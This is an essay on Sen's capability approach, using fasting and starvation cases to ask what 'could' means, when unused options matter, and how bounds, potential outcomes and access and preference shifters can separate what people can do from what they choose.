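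Some critics, including the philosopher Richard Arneson, care more about whether people do well than about whether they are able to. Pettit grants that these critics can regard the freedom to go without food or shelter as a luxury if it leaves people worse fed and housed. He thinks the better reason to protect this freedom is that losing it makes people dependent on others. Anyone with the power to stop people from refusing a good presumably also has the power to stop them from getting it, so a ruler who can force his subjects to eat could also starve them. This argument is convincing for a ruler whom nobody can restrain, but less so for a government that answers to the courts. Such a government might be able to make children go to school without being able to close the schools.

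The argument from endorsement is of limited help here. Intropi accepts that most people would still value basic things such as being alive if they had no choice about them, so endorsement gives little reason to protect the freedom to go without them. The same is probably true of food for most people, but neither Gandhi nor a man who fasts for his religion would endorse being fed by force.

Schokkaert reports that Sen answers differently, counting only what a person has an "actual ability to achieve". If someone's upbringing left him unable to make a certain kind of decision, the better option was never among his options, and an evaluator should not hold him responsible for passing it up. This makes the approach much less harsh. It also means that an evaluator cannot tell what a person's options are just by checking whether he has food at home.

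## When an option counts as available

Sen's example depends on the religious man being able to eat. Having plenty of food is good evidence that he can, but some people who have food cannot bring themselves to eat it. An evaluator has to decide whether such a person "could" eat before describing that person's capability set, and philosophers still disagree about what "could" means.

### What "could" means

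The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) discusses a well-known definition, the conditional analysis:

A person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried.

By this test, the religious man can eat because he would eat if he tried, but the poor woman can't because she would find no food. Other versions of the definition replace "tried" with "chose" or "wanted". The philosopher David Hume had much the same idea in 1748, when he described liberty as a power to act or not to act as the will decides. He thought everybody had it except prisoners in chains.

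Whether an option is available depends on what a person can do in her present situation. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racket has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability, because she cannot serve in that situation. The poor woman likewise has the general ability to eat but not the specific one. A capability set must record specific abilities if it is to contain only what a person could really achieve.

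In 1968 the philosopher Keith Lehrer described a counterexample to the conditional analysis. Someone offers him a bowl of candy that contains small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would, since nothing is wrong with his arm and nobody is guarding the bowl. According to the conditional analysis, he is therefore able to take one. But he can't choose to, and so he is "utterly unable to touch one".

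A defender of the analysis can restrict it to obstacles outside the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the ordinary notion of ability covers psychological obstacles as well. The restriction would also be awkward for Sen, because it would count a meal as an option for someone who can't make herself eat, and an evaluator would then have to say that she had turned it down.

The analysis can also fail in the other direction. When a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses, the test implies that she was unable to make it, although she makes such putts all the time. The defender can reasonably reply that she kept her general ability and lacked only the specific one on that occasion, but this reply isn't available in the candy case.

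Several philosophers have tried to repair the definition. Donald Davidson replaced trying with having desires and beliefs that would make the action reasonable, but Lehrer's man cannot have the required desire. Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a person can do something if there is a "practically available" action such that she would do the thing if she tried that action. This gives the right answer about the candy if reaching for a red ball is not practically available to the man. But they do not explain practical availability without relying on ability, which the definition was supposed to explain.

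Another approach, from David Lewis and Angelika Kratzer, makes the meaning of "can" depend on which facts the speaker holds fixed. Jane can ride her bicycle given her body and training, but she can't ride it given that somebody has stolen it. Both statements are true because the speaker holds different facts fixed in each.

This advice is useful because it makes anyone assessing capabilities say what she holds fixed. That should certainly include what food the person has. If she lets everything in the person's mind vary, Lehrer's man, who has an aversion to red candy, counts as able to take it. If she holds everything in the mind fixed, the religious man counts as unable to eat, because his resolve to fast is part of his mind, and then nobody who fasts could have done otherwise. She needs to hold an aversion fixed and let a resolve vary. One rough way to separate them is to ask whether the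 person would act differently if he came to think he had a good reason to. The religious man would presumably eat if his priest told him that God wanted him to, but Lehrer's man would leave the candy alone even if he was sure that he ought to take a piece. The test gives no clear answer for a believer whom no priest or argument could persuade, and in his case there may be no sharp line between fasting and being unable to eat.

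### The locked room and the poor believer

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (Book II, Chapter XXI), the English philosopher John Locke imagined a man whom people carry, asleep, into a room with someone he longs to see. They lock the door. The man wakes, is delighted with the company and stays. Locke thinks it is clear both that the man stays voluntarily and that he is not free to leave.

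For Locke, freedom is the power to do a thing or not do it, whichever one prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom* calls this a "two-way" power. The man in the room has only half of this power, because he would stay even if he wanted to go. Locke requires much less for an act to be voluntary. He says that even a paralysed man sits still voluntarily as long as he prefers sitting still to moving.

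A poor believer has no food this week, and she would have fasted even if she had some, for the same reasons as the religious man. She is as hungry as he is, but her options are the same as those of the poor woman who is looking for a meal.

Sen's notation does not capture the poor believer's case very well. If T is the set that contains only going without food, n/T describes both her and the poor woman, because it records what each did and could have done, but not why. Ordinary language has no good word for her case either. She would probably call it a fast, but on Sen's account she can't be denying herself a meal that she doesn't have. Like Locke's man, she gets what she prefers but would not have got the alternative. Pettit would say that this is not freedom.

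The cause of her hunger is also hard to identify. Some of Locke's readers have worried that if the man could not have left, his wish to stay can't be what keeps him there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that his stay can have two causes, his wish and the lock, each sufficient on its own. The believer's hunger also has two such causes, her faith and her poverty. Without her faith, she would still be hungry because she is too poor to buy food, and if she had food, she would still be hungry because she would fast. An investigator who considers only the second case might wrongly conclude that poverty has nothing to do with her hunger.

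In a version of Harry Frankfurt's 1969 case adapted to fasting, a meddler can alter a woman's brain and will do so if she is ever about to decide to eat. She never is, so the meddler does nothing, and she fasts for her own reasons. Most people think she could not have eaten but is still responsible for her fast. Some philosophers reply that she keeps a general ability to eat, which the meddler only stops her from using. If most people are right, we can consistently hold someone responsible for going hungry without thinking she could have eaten.

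### Harder cases

Like the religious man, a hunger striker in prison refuses meals he could eat. But he would much rather eat and have his demand met, and he does not have that option. An evaluator who asks only about food will correctly find that he can eat, but will miss that he is striking because he cannot both eat and have his demand met. If the prison then feeds him by force, his nourishment improves, but he loses the power to refuse.

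A person with anorexia may have a full fridge and a family begging her to eat. If her fear of food leaves her unable to choose it, she is in the same position as Lehrer's man. Eating is then not something she has, in Sen's words, an "actual ability to achieve". She is closer to the poor woman than to the religious man, although giving her more food won't help. Others with the illness might be able to eat with great effort, or only on some days, and no definition of ability can settle which is true of a particular patient.

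Robeyns faces the same difficulty in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*. She considers a welfare state that expects people to learn the local language in return for generous benefits. To be fair, the state must distinguish people who could learn but don't from people who can't, which she admits may be very hard in practice. When someone clearly can't choose for themselves, such as an infant or a person with advanced dementia, she thinks governments and families should look at how the person is doing rather than at what options the person has.

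Another woman goes without food because her family will beat her if she breaks a fast that she doesn't believe in. There is food on the table, and if she tried to eat it she would succeed, so by the conditional analysis she can eat. Locke would probably agree. He says that a prisoner is "perfectly at liberty" once his chains are off and the doors are open, even if darkness, bad weather or having nowhere else to sleep keeps him inside. In *The Concept of Voluntariness*, Olsaretti counts a choice as not voluntary if the person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative, where an objective standard of well-being settles what is acceptable. So the woman's fast is not voluntary, provided the beating is bad enough, although she is free to eat. The reverse is true of Locke's man in the locked room, who stays voluntarily although he is not free to go.

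Olsaretti's standard requires deciding how bad an alternative has to be before it is unacceptable. Sen's framework lets us postpone that decision, because a capability set contains combinations. The woman can eat and be beaten, or go hungry and stay safe, but she can't eat and stay safe, as the religious man can. Listing combinations in this way also works for milder penalties, such as an aunt's disapproval, without a rule about where coercion begins.

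The last case is a hungry woman who does not know that a charity is serving free meals round the corner. If she tried to eat, she would search her cupboards and go to bed hungry, so she fails the conditional test. But if she went for a walk in the right direction, she would get a meal, so she seems able to eat on Mandelkern and colleagues' definition.

Anthony Kenny notes that, given a pack of cards, he can pick out a card that is either red or black on request, but he can pick out a red one only by luck. Similarly, the hungry woman can walk in any direction, including the one that leads to a meal, but she can't find the meal on purpose. It seems best to leave the meal out of her capability set until somebody tells her about it, because she hasn't chosen her hunger any more than the poor woman has. However, she needs information, such as a leaflet, rather than more food.

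| Person | What happens | Is the alternative available? | Why the person acts this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious man | Goes hungry | Yes | Faith |
| Poor woman | Goes hungry | No | She has no food |
| Poor believer | Goes hungry | No | Faith, though poverty would be enough |
| Locke's man | Stays in the room | No, but he doesn't know that | He likes the company |
| Hunger striker | Goes hungry | Yes, but not with his demand met | Protest |
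| Person with anorexia | Goes hungry | Food is, but she may be unable to choose it | Fear of eating |
| Woman with a violent family | Goes hungry | Only with a beating | Fear of punishment |
| Woman who hasn't heard of the charity | Goes hungry | A meal is there, but she can't find it on purpose | She thinks there is no food |

### Missing options that make no difference

Sen's two people differ in both their options and their motives. The man has food but doesn't want to eat, while the woman wants to eat but has no food. Part of the contrast between them comes from their motives, though readers naturally attribute all of it to their options. The case of the poor believer lets us examine the two differences separately, because she differs from the religious man only in what is available to her and from the poor woman only in what she wants.

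A person eats if food is available and she is willing to eat it. She goes hungry if either condition fails or if both do, as with the poor believer.

Economists call a constraint "binding" if it changes what somebody does. A speed limit of 70 miles an hour does not bind a driver who never wants to go faster than 60. In the same way, a missing option binds only a person who would have taken it. Neither the poor woman nor the poor believer has food, but the lack of it binds only the woman, because the believer would have fasted anyway.

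This matters for measurement because the number of people who lack the option to eat can differ from the number who go hungry because they lack it. Suppose a district has 100 undernourished people. Seventy have no food and would eat if they could, ten have no food but would fast anyway, and twenty have food and are fasting. Eighty people lack the option to eat, but only seventy go hungry because they lack it. A free kitchen would give all eighty the option, and seventy of them would come to eat.

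Which number matters depends on the earlier dispute over unused options. Someone who accepts elementary evaluation will count seventy, because on that view the ten poor believers have lost nothing. Someone who thinks unused options have value of their own will want to count all eighty. A relief agency deciding how much rice to buy needs the figure of seventy, whatever it thinks about freedom.

Whether a constraint is binding can change while the constraint stays the same. The believer's poverty is not binding while she fasts, but it becomes binding when her week of fasting ends, because she will then want to eat and still have no food. It is also somewhat unclear what "would have fasted anyway" means for someone who has been poor all her life, since her devotion might have grown out of having nothing to eat.

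### Options that not everyone can take at once

All these cases describe a person's options as depending only on her and her surroundings. The economist Kaushik Basu, in a 1987 review of Sen's *Commodities and Capabilities*, objected that they also depend on what other people choose. Schokkaert explains the objection using a simple economy with two people and two goods.

Suppose Ann starts with ten loaves of bread and Ben with ten pints of milk, and a loaf trades for a pint. Each likes to have some of both, so they swap five for five. Since Ben takes five loaves and keeps five pints, Ann can have at most five loaves and five pints. Every other combination within those limits gives her less bread, less milk, or less of both. According to the textbook, though, she was free to choose any combination worth up to ten loaves, such as two loaves and eight pints, which would require three of the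 pints Ben is keeping. If she had wanted more milk, its price would have risen, and Ben's options would have changed as well.

Basu and López-Calva add that a government could make people look much freer without changing what anyone consumes. It could announce that Ben may also have ten loaves and one pint, a combination worth eleven loaves at the going rate. He prefers five of each, so he ignores the offer. The government could then offer him every other combination that he likes less than his own, which would make his official set of options far larger. They think, sensibly, that an assessment of a society should not depend on tricks like this. The government can make these offers only because it knows that Ben will never accept them, since if he did take ten loaves, Ann would have no bread.

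The two-person economy exaggerates the problem. Schokkaert notes that in an economy with many consumers, no single person's choices affect prices, so a shopper in a large town really can buy eight pints of milk. But the problem returns when we ask what all the shoppers could buy together, because the town's shops may have enough milk to sell eight pints to any one of them but not to all of them.

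Basu and López-Calva illustrate this with two examples. A hundred people attend a cocktail party with ten chairs. Most prefer to stand and talk, and one chair stays empty all evening. A hundred passengers have tickets for a train compartment with ten seats. Many would like to sit, but they are too polite to take the last seat, and it stays empty for the whole journey. The two scenes look the same, but Basu and López-Calva judge that everyone at the party is free to sit, while not everyone on the train is.

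Their judgement seems right, and the idea of a binding constraint helps to explain it. The party is ninety chairs short, but the shortage binds nobody, because everyone who wants a chair can have one. On the train the shortage does bind, because any one passenger could take the last seat but not everyone who wants to sit can. Fasting can be like either case. Forty monks might be fasting in a monastery that has ten dinners. If they are fasting for Lent and at most a few would ever break the fast, each of them can eat. If the abbot called the fast because there were only ten dinners, it would be misleading to say that all forty have the option of dinner.

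Robeyns describes two other ways in which one person's options can depend on what others choose. Two spouses may each be able to take a demanding job, but if they have small children, at most one of them can actually do so. Properly protecting a child from measles requires both access to the vaccine and enough other families choosing to vaccinate. Because some freedoms are conditional in these ways, Robeyns suggests that it may be better to look at what people have achieved as well as at their capability sets.

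Basu and López-Calva point out that the problem disappears if we describe the situation as a game, because a player's strategies are available to her whatever the others do. For example, any hungry person in a town can join the queue at the charity's kitchen, however many others join it. But this guarantees her only a place in the queue, not a meal, and capabilities are supposed to be about things like being nourished. Schokkaert raises the related problem of how to compare the capabilities of two people who have identical strategies but are in games where the other players' strategies differ.

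Schokkaert thinks refined functionings may cope better because they don't require a full description of everything each person could have chosen. Basu and López-Calva are more pessimistic, and suggest that for now economists may have to evaluate societies by achieved functionings alone. Economists would then be back to recording the religious man, the poor woman and the poor believer as undernourished, without distinguishing between them.

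## What outcomes alone can establish

An economist who records only who is undernourished can correct for an unlucky sample, such as one taken on the hungriest street in town, by surveying more people. But if even a perfect record of everyone's nourishment would fit several different answers about their options, a larger survey can't show which answer is right.

Statisticians and economists call this a problem of identification. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would be enough to work it out. *Identification*, teaching notes from the University of British Columbia, distinguishes this from estimation, which is learning about the quantity from a finite sample. Identification has to come first, because there is no point in refining an estimate of something that even infinite data could not determine. Lewbel counts over two dozen terms for identification in econometrics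 (Lewbel, 2018, *The Identification Zoo*). On the usual definition, a quantity in a statistical model is identifiable if different values of it always produce different distributions of data. Basse and Bojinov (2020) start from this definition in *A general theory of identification*. To show that a quantity is not identified, it is therefore enough to find two situations that differ in that quantity but produce exactly the same data.

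### A village of 1,000

Suppose each person either wants to eat or doesn't, and either can eat or can't. She eats only if she wants to and can. "Wants to" means that she would eat if she could, all things considered, so a man who is very hungry but determined to keep his fast does not want to eat in this sense. There are then four kinds of people, three of whom go without food.

The villages in the table are invented. They have 1,000 people each, and an observer records only whether each person eats.

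| | Eats? | Mixed village | Famine village | Fasting village |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to eat and can | Yes | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Can eat but doesn't want to (fasting) | No | 240 | 0 | 300 |
| Wants to eat but can't (starving) | No | 40 | 300 | 0 |
| Neither wants to nor can | No | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total able to eat** | | **940** | **700** | **1,000** |

The twenty people in the mixed village who neither want to eat nor can are in the same position as the poor believer. In all three villages, the observer sees 700 people eating and 300 not. Those 300 are all starving in the famine village and all fasting in the fasting village. The share of people able to eat is 70% in the famine village, 100% in the fasting village and 94% in the mixed village, so it can't be determined from the record of who eats.

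The observer still knows something. Let p be the share of people who eat, and let f be the share who could eat but choose not to. The share who are able to eat, a, is then

a = p + f.

The fasters are all among the people who don't eat, so f is at least 0 and at most 1 − p. Therefore

p ≤ a ≤ 1.

With p at 70%, somewhere between 70% and 100% of the village is able to eat. Economists call such limits bounds and the approach partial identification, because the data rule out some values but don't identify a single value. These bounds are as tight as the record allows, since any number of able people from 700 to 1,000 is consistent with it. For example, 830 people are able to eat if, of the 300 who don't eat, 130 are fasting and 170 are starving.

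A larger sample would make the observer surer of p. In a large country where exactly 70% of people eat, a random sample of 100 will usually give a figure within about nine percentage points of the truth, and a sample of 10,000 will usually come within one. A full census would give exactly 70%, but the observer still couldn't tell whether the other 30% could eat.

A relief agency deciding how much rice to buy needs to know how many people would come to a free kitchen. From the record alone, it can tell only that the number is between none and 300. Rice bought for the fasting village would go to waste, but if the agency bought none for the famine village, it would let 300 people starve.

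Assuming that people's wants are independent of their options does not help the observer work out how many can eat. Under that assumption, the share who eat is the share who want to eat multiplied by the share who can. If 70% eat, it could be that everyone wants to and 70% can, that 70% want to and everyone can, or that about 84% want to and about 84% can. The share who can eat could still be anywhere from 70% to 100%, the same range as without the assumption.

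A record of who eats also can't prove that a larger share of people are able to eat in one place than in another. Suppose 95% of people eat in one town and 70% in another. The share able to eat is between 95% and 100% in the first town and between 70% and 100% in the second, so it could be higher in the second. The same problem arises in any comparison, because the upper bound is always 100%.

### What eating proves

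The bounds are lopsided because eating shows that a woman could eat, but going hungry doesn't show whether she could have. The one exception is when she eats by luck. A hungry woman who wanders into a charity's kitchen without knowing it was there gets a meal she could not have found on purpose.

The record therefore could not disprove an official's claim that all 1,000 villagers were able to eat. It would disprove a campaigner's claim that 350 were unable to, since 700 people ate and at most 300 can have lacked the option. This kind of data cannot refute an optimistic claim about people's freedom, however wrong the claim is, which seems a good reason not to base such a claim on it.

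Going hungry can still be evidence that someone lacked food, without proving it. In the mixed village, a person picked at random has a 94% chance of being able to eat. If the observer learns that this person isn't eating, the chance falls to 240 in 300, or 80%. In the famine village, it falls from 70% to zero. How much the observer should conclude from someone's hunger therefore depends on the person's village, which the observer doesn't know.

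Considering more functionings creates more possibilities to confuse. In *Choices, capabilities, and unanswered questions*, a blog post drafted in 2014, the health economist Chris Sampson considers two yes-or-no functionings, which we can call A and B. A person may be able to do neither, only A, only B, or both, and may then do any or none of the things she is able to do. This gives nine combinations of what she can do and what she does, but an observer sees only four different outcomes. Someone who does both must be able to do both, but someone who does neither could have any of the four capability sets.

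Ten functionings counted in this way give 59,049 combinations but only 1,024 outcomes. Even this count is too simple, because it leaves out people who can do either of two things but not both, such as the tenant who can afford to eat or to heat her flat.

Achieving something also proves only that the person had that option. Saith (2001), in *Capabilities*, contrasts a free person with a prisoner who is just as well fed and clothed. The prisoner's meals show that he can eat, but not whether he could refuse. This question doesn't arise in the village model, which assumes that anyone can go without food. That is true of most people but false of a hunger striker whose guards feed him by force. The record alone therefore shows that each of the 700 villagers who eat had the option of eating, but not whether they had another.

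### When achievement is a fair stand-in

The record becomes much more useful if the observer knows that few people would turn the option down. Let q be the largest share of people who might not want to eat. No more than this share can be fasting, so the bounds become

p ≤ a ≤ p + q,

or 100% if p + q comes to more than that. If at most 2% of the village would refuse food, between 70% and 72% are able to eat. If nobody would refuse it, the figure is exactly 70%, and achievement and ability are the same thing.

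Sen relies on an assumption of this kind when he uses life expectancy as a sign of freedom. The option to live longer, he says, is "typically grabbed by each individual". In a footnote he adds that the abilities to live and to die are not symmetrical, because people can nearly always end their lives but can't always survive an illness. So when people die young, the natural explanation is that they could not have lived longer.

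His comparison between South Africa and Sri Lanka needs even less than this. Sri Lankans lived 16 years longer on average. If the two countries had offered the same freedom to live long, South Africans would have had to turn down about 16 more years of life, on average, than Sri Lankans did, which nobody believes. In general, a comparison between two places is safe as long as the gap in their achievements is larger than any plausible difference in how many people turn the option down.

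Sen's figures for Sri Lanka over time support a similar inference. The country introduced free or subsidised food in 1942 and greatly expanded its medical services in the same decade. Between 1940 and 1950, the death rate fell from 20.6 to 12.6 per thousand. We could explain this fall without any increase in freedom only by supposing that very many people in 1940 could have gone on living but preferred not to.

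Life expectancy is a somewhat worse guide to small differences. Many people choose to smoke even though hardly anyone wants to die early, so a country where many people smoke by choice might have a shorter life expectancy than its citizens' options would allow. A one-year gap between two rich countries could easily reflect different tastes.

For many other functionings, turning the option down is normal. Most people who are free to stand for parliament never do, so we can infer very little from a low number of candidates about how many people could have stood. Saith reports a method that Bengt-Christer Ysander suggested in 1993 for estimating capabilities in such cases. The investigator starts with a model of the probability that a person with a certain capability will visibly use it. For instance, people with a given degree of political freedom have some probability of joining an organisation,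 making speeches or writing to newspapers.

Suppose ten people in a town write to the newspaper about politics. If one in fifty people who are free to write does so, about 500 people are free to write. If one in twenty does, only about 200 are. The conclusion therefore depends largely on the probability assumed in the model. Saith also notes that whether people use one freedom may depend on others, such as education, and that the right model depends on a country's institutions. Under political regulation or social sanctions, people may go on doing the same things while their options shrink dramatically. For example, if the government bans criticism of itself but the ten letter-writers only ever complained about the roads, the newspaper will print the same letters.

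Economists face the same problem when they study what people want rather than what people could have chosen. They usually infer preferences from choices, which works only if they know what the options were. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, give the example of a researcher who knows which college each student attends but not which colleges admitted her. The student's choice shows which college she likes best if they all admitted her, but shows nothing about her tastes if only one did. In the village, too, the observer can't tell how many people want to eat. The share could be anywhere from 70% to 100%, because someone who goes without food may lack the wish to eat, the food, or both.

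### The general problem of unseen alternatives

The difficulty with the village is an example of a problem that affects all research into causes. Suppose a nine-year-old spends a year on a new arithmetic course and then takes a test. To know what the course did for her, we would need to compare her score with the one she would have got after a year on the ordinary course. She can't take both courses in the same year, so we can never have both scores. Holland (1986) named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" in *Statistics and Causal Inference*.

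In Holland's notation, Y<sub>t</sub>(u) is the result for person u if she gets a treatment t, and Y<sub>c</sub>(u) is her result if she gets the alternative, c. Statisticians call these her potential outcomes. The effect of the treatment on her is

Y<sub>t</sub>(u) − Y<sub>c</sub>(u),

and an observer only ever sees one of the two terms.

For the hungry villagers, let t be trying to eat and c be not trying, and let the result Y be 1 if the person eats and 0 if she doesn't. According to the conditional analysis of ability, whether someone is able to eat is given by Y<sub>t</sub>, the result if she tries. The poor woman tries and fails, so her Y<sub>t</sub> is 0. The religious man doesn't try, so we observe only his Y<sub>c</sub>, which is also 0, and not the Y<sub>t</sub> that would show whether he is able to eat.

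The observer in the village knows less than Holland's researcher, who knows who took which course, because the record of who eats doesn't show who tried. Suppose the observer in the mixed village also learns that 740 people tried to eat and that 40 of them failed. Those 40 couldn't eat. The observer still doesn't know whether the 260 who didn't try could have eaten, so the share able to eat is now between 70% and 96%. Knowing who tried removes four of the thirty points of uncertainty, and the other twenty-six come from the fundamental problem.

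Holland thought we could still learn about causes despite this problem, and he describes two ways to do so. One is to assume that things stay the same from one occasion to the next, as we all do when we flick a switch and conclude that we turned on the light. An observer who saw the religious man eat on Monday might likewise assume that he could have eaten on Tuesday, when he fasted. The other way is to estimate an average instead of an effect for each person. If the observer could get a random group from the mixed village to try to eat, about 94% of them would succeed, which is the right figure for the whole village, but this would not show which of the villagers who were left to fast could have eaten. Both methods depend on assumptions that Holland calls untestable. Food may have run out on Monday night, and devout people are unlikely to break a fast for a study.

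The computer scientist Judea Pearl generalized the point by sorting questions about causes into three layers, called seeing, doing and imagining. *Seeing* covers which things tend to occur together, such as how many people with a certain income are undernourished. *Doing* covers what would happen if somebody intervened, for example by opening a free kitchen. *Imagining* covers what would have happened to particular people if things had gone differently, given what did happen to them. Whether a man who went hungry last week would have eaten if he had tried belongs to this last layer. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) also puts questions about how people would have fared under a treatment other than the one they got in this layer. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) restates Pearl's layers in terms of Holland's potential outcomes, and the two fit together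 naturally.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses an invented example to show how much the layers can differ. Among patients who take a certain drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if doctors gave the drug to everybody, only 25% would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40% would. The drug looks good because doctors mostly prescribe it for a symptom that occurs only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. A trial would show that the drug does harm on average. But even a trial could not directly establish how many of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug, because nobody can go back and treat them. Bareinboim and colleagues can calculate the answer, about 2%, because they made up the mechanism that decides who lives. Sen likewise knows that the religious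 man in his example could eat because he made up the example.

They prove that data from one layer almost always leave some questions at the higher layers unsettled. "Almost always" is used in a technical sense, meaning that the exceptions make up a vanishingly small part of all possible causal mechanisms. No amount of data or computing power removes this limit. According to *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), data from seeing always leave some questions about doing unsettled, unless the researcher makes assumptions about causes.

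Even given the theorem, outcomes can answer some questions about what people could have done. For example, the observer knows that the 700 villagers who ate were able to eat. The argument about the village also doesn't depend on the theorem, since two villages with the same record and different options are enough to prove it. The theorem shows that the same problem arises in nearly every case, including more realistic ones.

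Sen accepted this limit for his own approach. He acknowledged in *Inequality Reexamined* (1992) that capability sets are not directly observable, according to *Empirische Studien zum Capability Ansatz auf der Grundlage von Befragungen* (Leßmann 2011), a German survey of empirical work on capabilities. Researchers can observe only one member of the set, the combination of functionings that the person achieves. Sen therefore thought that they would have to compromise between what they ultimately care about and what information they can get.

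### Telling them apart in practice

In ordinary life, people can easily tell whether someone is fasting or starving, so all this may seem overdone. A visitor to the religious man's house would see his full larder and his prayer book, and would not think he needed help.

Schokkaert explains why this is no objection. He points out that Sen's example assumes the surroundings contain enough clues to distinguish the two people reliably. The visitor succeeds by using one of these clues, the larder, which isn't part of a record of nourishment.

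A more interesting version of the objection is that a fuller record of *outcomes* might contain the clues. Suppose that 150 of the 300 villagers who don't eat live in large, well-heated houses. Anyone who can pay for such a house could presumably have bought food instead, so these 150 were able to eat, which means that at least 85% of the village was able to. This inference is often sound, but it would fail in a besieged town where money can't buy bread, or for someone with anorexia.

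However, each achievement shows only that somebody had an option, so recording more of them can raise the lower bound but cannot reduce the upper one. The other 150 villagers, who live in shacks, may be destitute, or they may be ascetics who gave up their houses as well as food. To bring the upper bound below 100%, the observer needs a different kind of evidence, such as wages too low to buy grain or an empty shop.

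## What changes in circumstances can reveal

An observer who sees 700 of the 1,000 villagers eating can't tell how many of the other 300 could eat. She can learn more by counting again after something has changed. In the mixed village, a delivery of free food can serve as an access shifter, which changes what people can do but not what they want. The sunset that ends the day's fast can serve as a preference shifter, which changes only what people want.

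### Free food and sunset

Suppose someone brings enough free food for the whole village at noon on a fast day. The 700 people who were eating keep eating. The 240 who were fasting already had food and still don't want to eat. The 40 who were starving now eat, which raises the number of people eating to 740. The 20 who had no food and didn't want any now have some, but they don't eat it. The increase of 40 is therefore the number of people who wanted to eat and couldn't.

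On another fast day there is no free food, and the observer counts again after sunset, when everyone wants to eat. The 240 fasters join the 700, so 940 people eat. The 60 who have no food still do not eat.

| Number eating | Usual food supply | Free food for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| During the fast | 700 | 740 |
| After sunset | 940 | 1,000 |

Somewhat surprisingly, each change reveals the factor it leaves alone, so an observer who wants to find out what people can do should change what they want. When everybody is given free food during the fast, everyone who wants to eat does, which shows that 740 people want to. After sunset everybody wants to eat, so the 940 people who eat are all those who have food.

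She learns from the free food alone that 40 people had no food, but not whether the 260 who still don't eat had any. The share of the village able to eat before the delivery could therefore be anywhere from 70% to 96%, the same range she would get from learning who had tried. She learns the exact share, 94%, from sunset alone, but not how many of the 60 people without food would have eaten during the fast. With both results, she can subtract the 40 who would have eaten from the 60 who had no food, which leaves 20 who would have fasted even with food.

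So expanding people's options reveals only binding constraints, meaning those that had stopped people from doing what they would have chosen. A government that handed out free food and saw 40 more people eat might conclude that 40 people had lacked food, when 60 had and 20 of them chose not to eat. The error can be much larger. If a country lifts a ban on women driving and a tenth of women get a licence, the ban had still taken the option away from every woman.

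Real changes rarely reach everybody. Suppose free food reaches only half of the people who have none, and sunset changes the minds of only 80% of those who were unwilling to eat. Then 720 people eat with free food, 892 after sunset and 920 with both. Free food alone adds 20 people to the original 700 and sunset alone adds 192, for a total of 212. Both changes together add 220, so eight people ate only because both changes reached them. These eight are among the 20 who had no food and didn't want any. The observer can't detect the other twelve, because at least one of the changes missed them.

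### How the experiments can mislead

The sunset experiment fails if sunset also changes what people can do. For example, a charity kitchen may open at sunset during a fast. If it feeds 50 of the 60 people without food, 990 people eat, and the observer concludes that only ten had no food during the day. She makes the opposite error if the shops close at sunset. Thirty fasters who could have bought a meal at noon might then find nothing to buy, and she would count them among the people who could not have eaten. This can also happen if the shops stay open but run out of food because the fasters all want supper at once.

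The calculation also assumes that everybody wants to eat after sunset. If 15 people who have food are keeping a longer fast, only 925 people eat, and the observer wrongly counts those 15 as having no food. Even if she doubts that everybody wants to eat, she can still conclude that at least 925 people are able to.

Free food can change what people want, too. The smell of cooking might tempt ten people to break their fast, and the observer would think 50 people had been starving. Or ten of the starving might be too ashamed to accept charity, and she would count only 30. Some people who have gone without for years may have stopped wanting what they couldn't get, and they might take weeks to start coming, so a count on the first day would miss them.

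She can detect some of these failures by making the fourth count, with free food after sunset. Everybody should then be eating, so if only 985 are, either some people are still unwilling or the food didn't reach them. But this count can't reveal the charity kitchen, since all 1,000 people eat whether or not it opens. To discover it, she has to find out what else happens in the village at sunset.

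### Clinics that turn patients away

Economists who study demand have a similar problem when consumers can't always get what they most want. In *Demand Analysis under Latent Choice Constraints*, Agarwal and Somaini (2025) assume that each consumer gets her favourite among the products that would accept her, as a college accepts a student. The researcher sees what she gets but not what else she could have had. They show how to infer preferences, choice sets and how the two are related by using an access shifter, which affects only which products would accept her, and a preference shifter, which affects only what she prefers.

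When there is only one product, their proof works like the calculation in the village. It compares the share of people who get the product under four conditions, with each shifter at two settings. In the village, the number of people who need both changes is

1,000 − 740 − 940 + 700 = 20.

Agarwal and Somaini repeat this with smaller and smaller changes in the two shifters. They can then work out how many people have each combination of degree of liking and degree of access, and they extend the argument step by step to any number of products. They can do this only over the range in which the shifters vary, just as the observer learned nothing about the twelve people her changes missed.

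They also prove that a researcher needs either an access shifter or additional assumptions to recover preferences when some people may lack some options, even if the preference shifter varies without limit. The same is true in the village, where sunset shows that 60 people have no food but not how many of them wanted to eat earlier.

Agarwal and Somaini apply the method to kidney dialysis in California, using data on more than 40,000 patients who began treatment between 2015 and 2018 at about 550 clinics. Medicare, the American public insurer, covers nearly everyone with kidney failure, so price has little effect on where patients go. But clinics have limited machines and nurses and may turn patients away. The data show which clinic each patient went to, but not which others would have accepted them.

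The access shifter is how crowded a clinic is on the day the patient starts, compared with its usual number of patients. The preference shifter is the clinic's distance from the patient's home, which matters because most patients go three times a week for several hours. Clinics with unusually many patients took fewer new ones, and patients travelled further when the clinics near them were crowded. A patient had only an estimated 59.1% chance of being accepted by her first-choice clinic. A model that ignored the refusals would rank the largest clinics as the most desirable, when some simply had more room.

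The crowding measure would fail as an access shifter if patients avoided crowded clinics. Agarwal and Somaini reply that patients should care about how crowded a clinic is in the long run, and that crowding on a particular day is a poor guide to that. The correlation between a clinic's excess patients in one year and the next is only 0.06. This is a good reply, although the 59.1% figure also depends on the formulas they use to make the estimation manageable, which the general proof doesn't rely on.

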